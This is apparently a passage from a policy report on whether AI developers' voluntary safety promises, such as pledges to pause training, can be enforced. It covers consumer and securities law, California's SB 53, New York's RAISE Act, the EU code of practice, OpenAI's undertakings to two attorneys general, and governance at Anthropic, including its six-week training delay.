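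All these laws punish a company for misleading people, which is different from breaking a promise. If the developer never intended to stop, or continued training while telling customers that it had stopped, a regulator would have a plausible case. If it made the promise honestly and then announced that it had changed its mind, it might not have misled anyone. Consumer law gives Anthropic's critics little help because the company announced that it was giving up its promise to pause.

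#### Misleading investors

Investors can sue over false safety claims, too. In January 2019 a dam at a Vale mine in Brazil collapsed and killed 270 people. Vale, whose shares traded in New York, had assured investors that its dams were safe. The SEC alleged that Vale knew the dam did not meet international standards, and in 2023 the company agreed to pay $55.9 million.

A vague promise is legally safer for a company than a specific claim. After Hewlett-Packard's chief executive resigned in 2010 over breaches of its ethics code, shareholders sued, arguing that the code had misled them. An appeal court ruled against them in 2017 because the code was aspirational and did not guarantee that everyone would obey it. A developer could defend a promise to develop AI "responsibly" in the same way, but could not so easily use that defence for a statement that it had tested a particular model.

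These rules matter more now that Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public. American law makes it easier for investors to sue over false statements in share-sale documents, because they do not have to prove fraud. Such lawsuits would still protect investors' money rather than public safety. If a developer broke a safety promise and its share price rose, its investors would have no loss to claim for.

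#### OpenAI's undertakings to two attorneys general

OpenAI began as a charity, and American state attorneys general supervise charities. When it wanted to reorganise its business in 2025, it therefore needed the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, not to object. In October it gave both attorneys general undertakings that the non-profit OpenAI Foundation would keep control of the company, and that the Foundation's safety committee could require safety measures, including halting a model's release. It also undertook that the company's directors would have to consider its mission, and not shareholders' profits, on safety questions.

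These undertakings are firmer than the Seoul commitments because OpenAI made them to attorneys general who could have opposed the reorganisation in court and can still take legal action to protect the charity. But nobody else can enforce them. A customer, a rival or the British government could at most complain to the attorneys general. The undertakings also let OpenAI's own committee decide whether to halt a release, so an attorney general would struggle to object if the committee considered a dangerous model and approved it.

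Australia has a more general version of this tool. Under section 87B of its Competition and Consumer Act, the competition regulator can accept a written undertaking from a company and ask a court to enforce it. If Parliament gave the planned AI safety regulator the same power, it could make a developer's voluntary promise enforceable without waiting for detailed rules.

#### Laws about published frameworks

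California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, comes closest to legally binding a developer to its own safety commitments. It requires high-revenue developers that train the largest models to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company that breaches its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the fine. The Act also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

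The developer in the example might therefore break the law by continuing to train if its framework promised that it would stop. But it could revise the framework first. SB 53 lets a company make a significant change as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and the company does not have to list the commitments it has weakened. Zhu proposes requiring such a list, which would be a very small burden on companies and would let outsiders see how the framework had become weaker.

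The law also gives companies a reason to promise less, because the attorney general can more easily prove that a developer broke a commitment to a precise threshold than a statement that it "may consider" pausing. Some duties in SB 53 avoid this problem because they apply whatever the company has promised. For example, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify outside bodies of incidents, but it must still report a critical safety incident to California within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

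New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's law. It sets a shorter normal deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours, and allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

Both laws leave open which document counts. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California and the EU, so an attorney general would probably start with that rather than the better-known Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Zhu, version 3.0 of the policy moved Anthropic's promises about security audits into the compliance framework without telling readers where they had gone. The promises may be easier to enforce there, although the move made them harder to find.

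#### The European code of practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is also voluntary, but the AI Act is binding. A developer that signs the code can use it to show that it meets its duties under the Act, and one that refuses has to show this some other way. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral have signed. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta has declined, which does not exempt it from any duty in the Act.

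A signatory with a model that poses systemic risk must give its framework to the European AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The signatory must also send the office any update within five business days, with a record of how and why the framework changed. Mistral, which has published no framework under the Seoul commitments, would therefore have to give one to the AI Office if it had such a model.

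Under California's SB 53, the attorney general mainly asks whether the company followed its framework. The European Commission can also ask whether the framework is good enough. A developer that removed its promise to stop training could satisfy SB 53 by publishing its reasons, but it would still have to convince the Commission that it was keeping its model's risks acceptable.

### Who inside a company can make and withdraw a promise

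A chief executive can usually speak for a company and sign contracts for it, but company leaders do not always speak in that role. In July 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI were among 1,171 people who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow AI development. They signed as employees of frontier companies, so their signatures did not commit those companies to slowing down.

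The board of directors can overrule or dismiss the chief executive it appointed, but this power can be hard to use. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, but he returned within five days after investors objected and nearly all the staff threatened to leave. Most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

Safety frameworks often don't make clear who can stop a model. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic described a senior risk officer in any detail, and that seven of the 12 companies did not commit to involving internal auditors. The Future of Life Institute could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release against its executives' wishes. It also recommended that OpenAI stop letting its leaders override the company's internal safety advisers.

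The people who elect the board have the final say on whether a company keeps its safety commitments. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes, so he can replace any director who insists on keeping a promise he wants to drop. At Anthropic, according to the documents it filed for its share sale in October 2026, a Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold shares in the company. A company belonging to the seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on almost everything else, so ordinary shareholders will have almost no control.

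#### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident had prompted the delay, according to a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym 2026). Anthropic chose this short pause nine months after giving up its promise to pause.

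The delay shows that a developer can restrain itself, at some sacrifice, without a legal duty to do so. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the company could have shortened the delay. If it had announced in December that it was starting early, no customer or government would have had an obvious claim against it. Starting secretly would have risked action by California for making a false statement about its safety practices, and by investors who bought shares believing its announcement of the delay.

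The trust could not have directly ordered the company to wait longer. Its main power is to choose directors, who could instruct or replace the chief executive. This would be slow, and the trustees would first need to know that something was wrong.

Amodei also wrote that he opposed stopping AI development and believed AI could be built safely, but that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Lifland, 2026) argues that developers should pause as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement. Whichever is right about the timing, nobody else can enforce a promise that depends on the company's own beliefs. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, made a similar complaint about earlier slowdowns, telling Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and "not just ad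 hoc decisions to slow down".

### A chief executive compared with a minister

A chief executive who can announce a safety promise and later withdraw it is somewhat like a British minister, who can usually take the country into a treaty and out again without Parliament voting in favour. This comparison is this report's own, not an established legal idea. In both cases, outsiders need to know who could stop that person from reversing the decision. A board that supports the chief executive may not prevent a reversal, just as a Commons majority that supports the government may not.

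A minister who ratifies a treaty creates an obligation to other states that survives a change of mind or of government. Under the Training Treaty, that obligation would last for 12 months after notice of withdrawal. A chief executive's published promise normally creates no such obligation, and a successor could rewrite it the next day.

On the other hand, the chief executive controls the conduct that the promise is about. Amodei's company could stop a training run by telling its staff to stop, but a minister who had only ratified a treaty could not stop one. A company's pledge is therefore less durable than a treaty, but the person making it can carry it out, which the minister may be unable to do.

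A developer could make its pledge harder to abandon by adopting a rule like the one in Denmark, where the government needs parliament's consent to leave a treaty that parliament approved. Anthropic, for example, could amend its certificate of incorporation to require the trust's consent before the company weakens a promise to pause. Shareholders, or the trust itself, might then be able to sue if the company ignored the rule. The public still could not sue, and the founders and the trust could agree to drop the promise.
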